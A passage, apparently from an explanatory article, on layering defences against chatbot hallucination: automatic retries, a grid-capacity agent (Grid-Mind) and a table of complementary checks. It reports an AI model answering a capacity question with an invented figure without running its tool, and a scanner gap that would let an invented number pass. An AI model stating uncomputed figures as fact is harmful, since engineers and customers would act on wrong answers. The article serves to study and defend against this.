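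The figures come from a test set with many ambiguous requests, so normal traffic would probably have a lower error rate. Most of the failures without defences were empty results rather than confident mistakes, so the fall from 17.4% to 9.6% does not measure hallucination alone.

Melo can also retry when a search finds too few songs. Another model call notes the likely reason and suggests a change, such as a wider region or genre. Unlike blind regeneration, this gives the next attempt new search results. Retries happened in 5.8% of test sessions and succeeded in 59% of those, and sessions with a retry took about 16 seconds longer. Wang and colleagues checked the recovered sessions by hand and found that 23% had lost an important part of what the user asked for. A shop's chatbot shouldn't relax a question in this way, because a customer who asks about kettles needs the rule for kettles.

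### When a model skips its tool

A calculator or database can't prevent a hallucination if the model never uses it. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that helps engineers decide whether an electricity grid can take a new connection. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked how much load one point on a test grid could take, and it answered about 127 megawatts without running the calculation. The correct limit was 3.9 megawatts.

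Shamseldein added three defences. An instruction tells the model not to give such figures unless they come from a calculation. A program recognises questions about capacity and runs the calculation itself, before the language model can answer. A final scanner looks for figures in the reply and adds a warning if the model used no suitable tool.

Running the calculation automatically is the strongest defence, because the model can't skip it. It works only for questions the program recognises, and the scanner covers some of the rest. But the scanner checks only whether the model used a tool, not whether each figure came from it. A model could run one calculation and invent a second number without triggering a warning.

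When Shamseldein removed the automatic calculation and the scanner, the models still invented no figures. DeepSeek-V3 answered ten prompts and DeepSeek-R1 answered eight, and both used the tool for every capacity question. The test found no reduction in hallucination from the two defences, but it can't rule one out. A model that invented a figure in 30% of its replies would still invent none in eight replies about one time in 17. The instruction also stayed in place, and it may have been enough for these prompts. The automatic calculation did make replies faster, cutting DeepSeek-R1's average from 94 seconds to 28.

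The shop could likewise make its order lookup run automatically whenever a customer asks about a return.

### Which pairs complement each other

Two defences complement each other when they use different evidence or act on different causes of error. None of these experiments changed the chatbot's tone, so they don't show whether removing a warm persona adds anything to the other methods.

| Pair | What the combination adds | Errors that can escape both |
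|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and an honesty instruction | The instruction covers questions for which the search finds no answer | A clear but outdated page |
| Retrieval and a separate groundedness check | The check catches claims that the model adds to the text | Missing or outdated pages |
| A lookup and rules for using its results | The rules stop the model from relying on weak matches | Wrong records |
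| A calculation tool and code that runs it automatically | The model can't skip the tool | Wrong inputs, or questions the code doesn't recognise |
| Repeated samples and a rephrased question | Little, because both measure consistency | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Several language models judging the same text | Some benefit from a second opinion, then very little | Errors that look plausible to all of them |

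Hintsanen's test gives a small example of what an honesty instruction can add to retrieval. When the supplied text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on three of ten questions without the instruction and on none with it. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar combination in a system for tax questions. The system must cite a retrieved passage for its claims, and it abstains mostly when the search finds only loosely related text.

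The shop can measure how much two defences overlap by running both checks on 100 known hallucinations from its own chatbot and counting how many pass both. If each check misses 20, anywhere from 0 to 20 could pass both. A result near 4 would suggest that the checks are close to independent. A result near 20 would mean that the second check adds delay and false alarms but stops almost nothing new.
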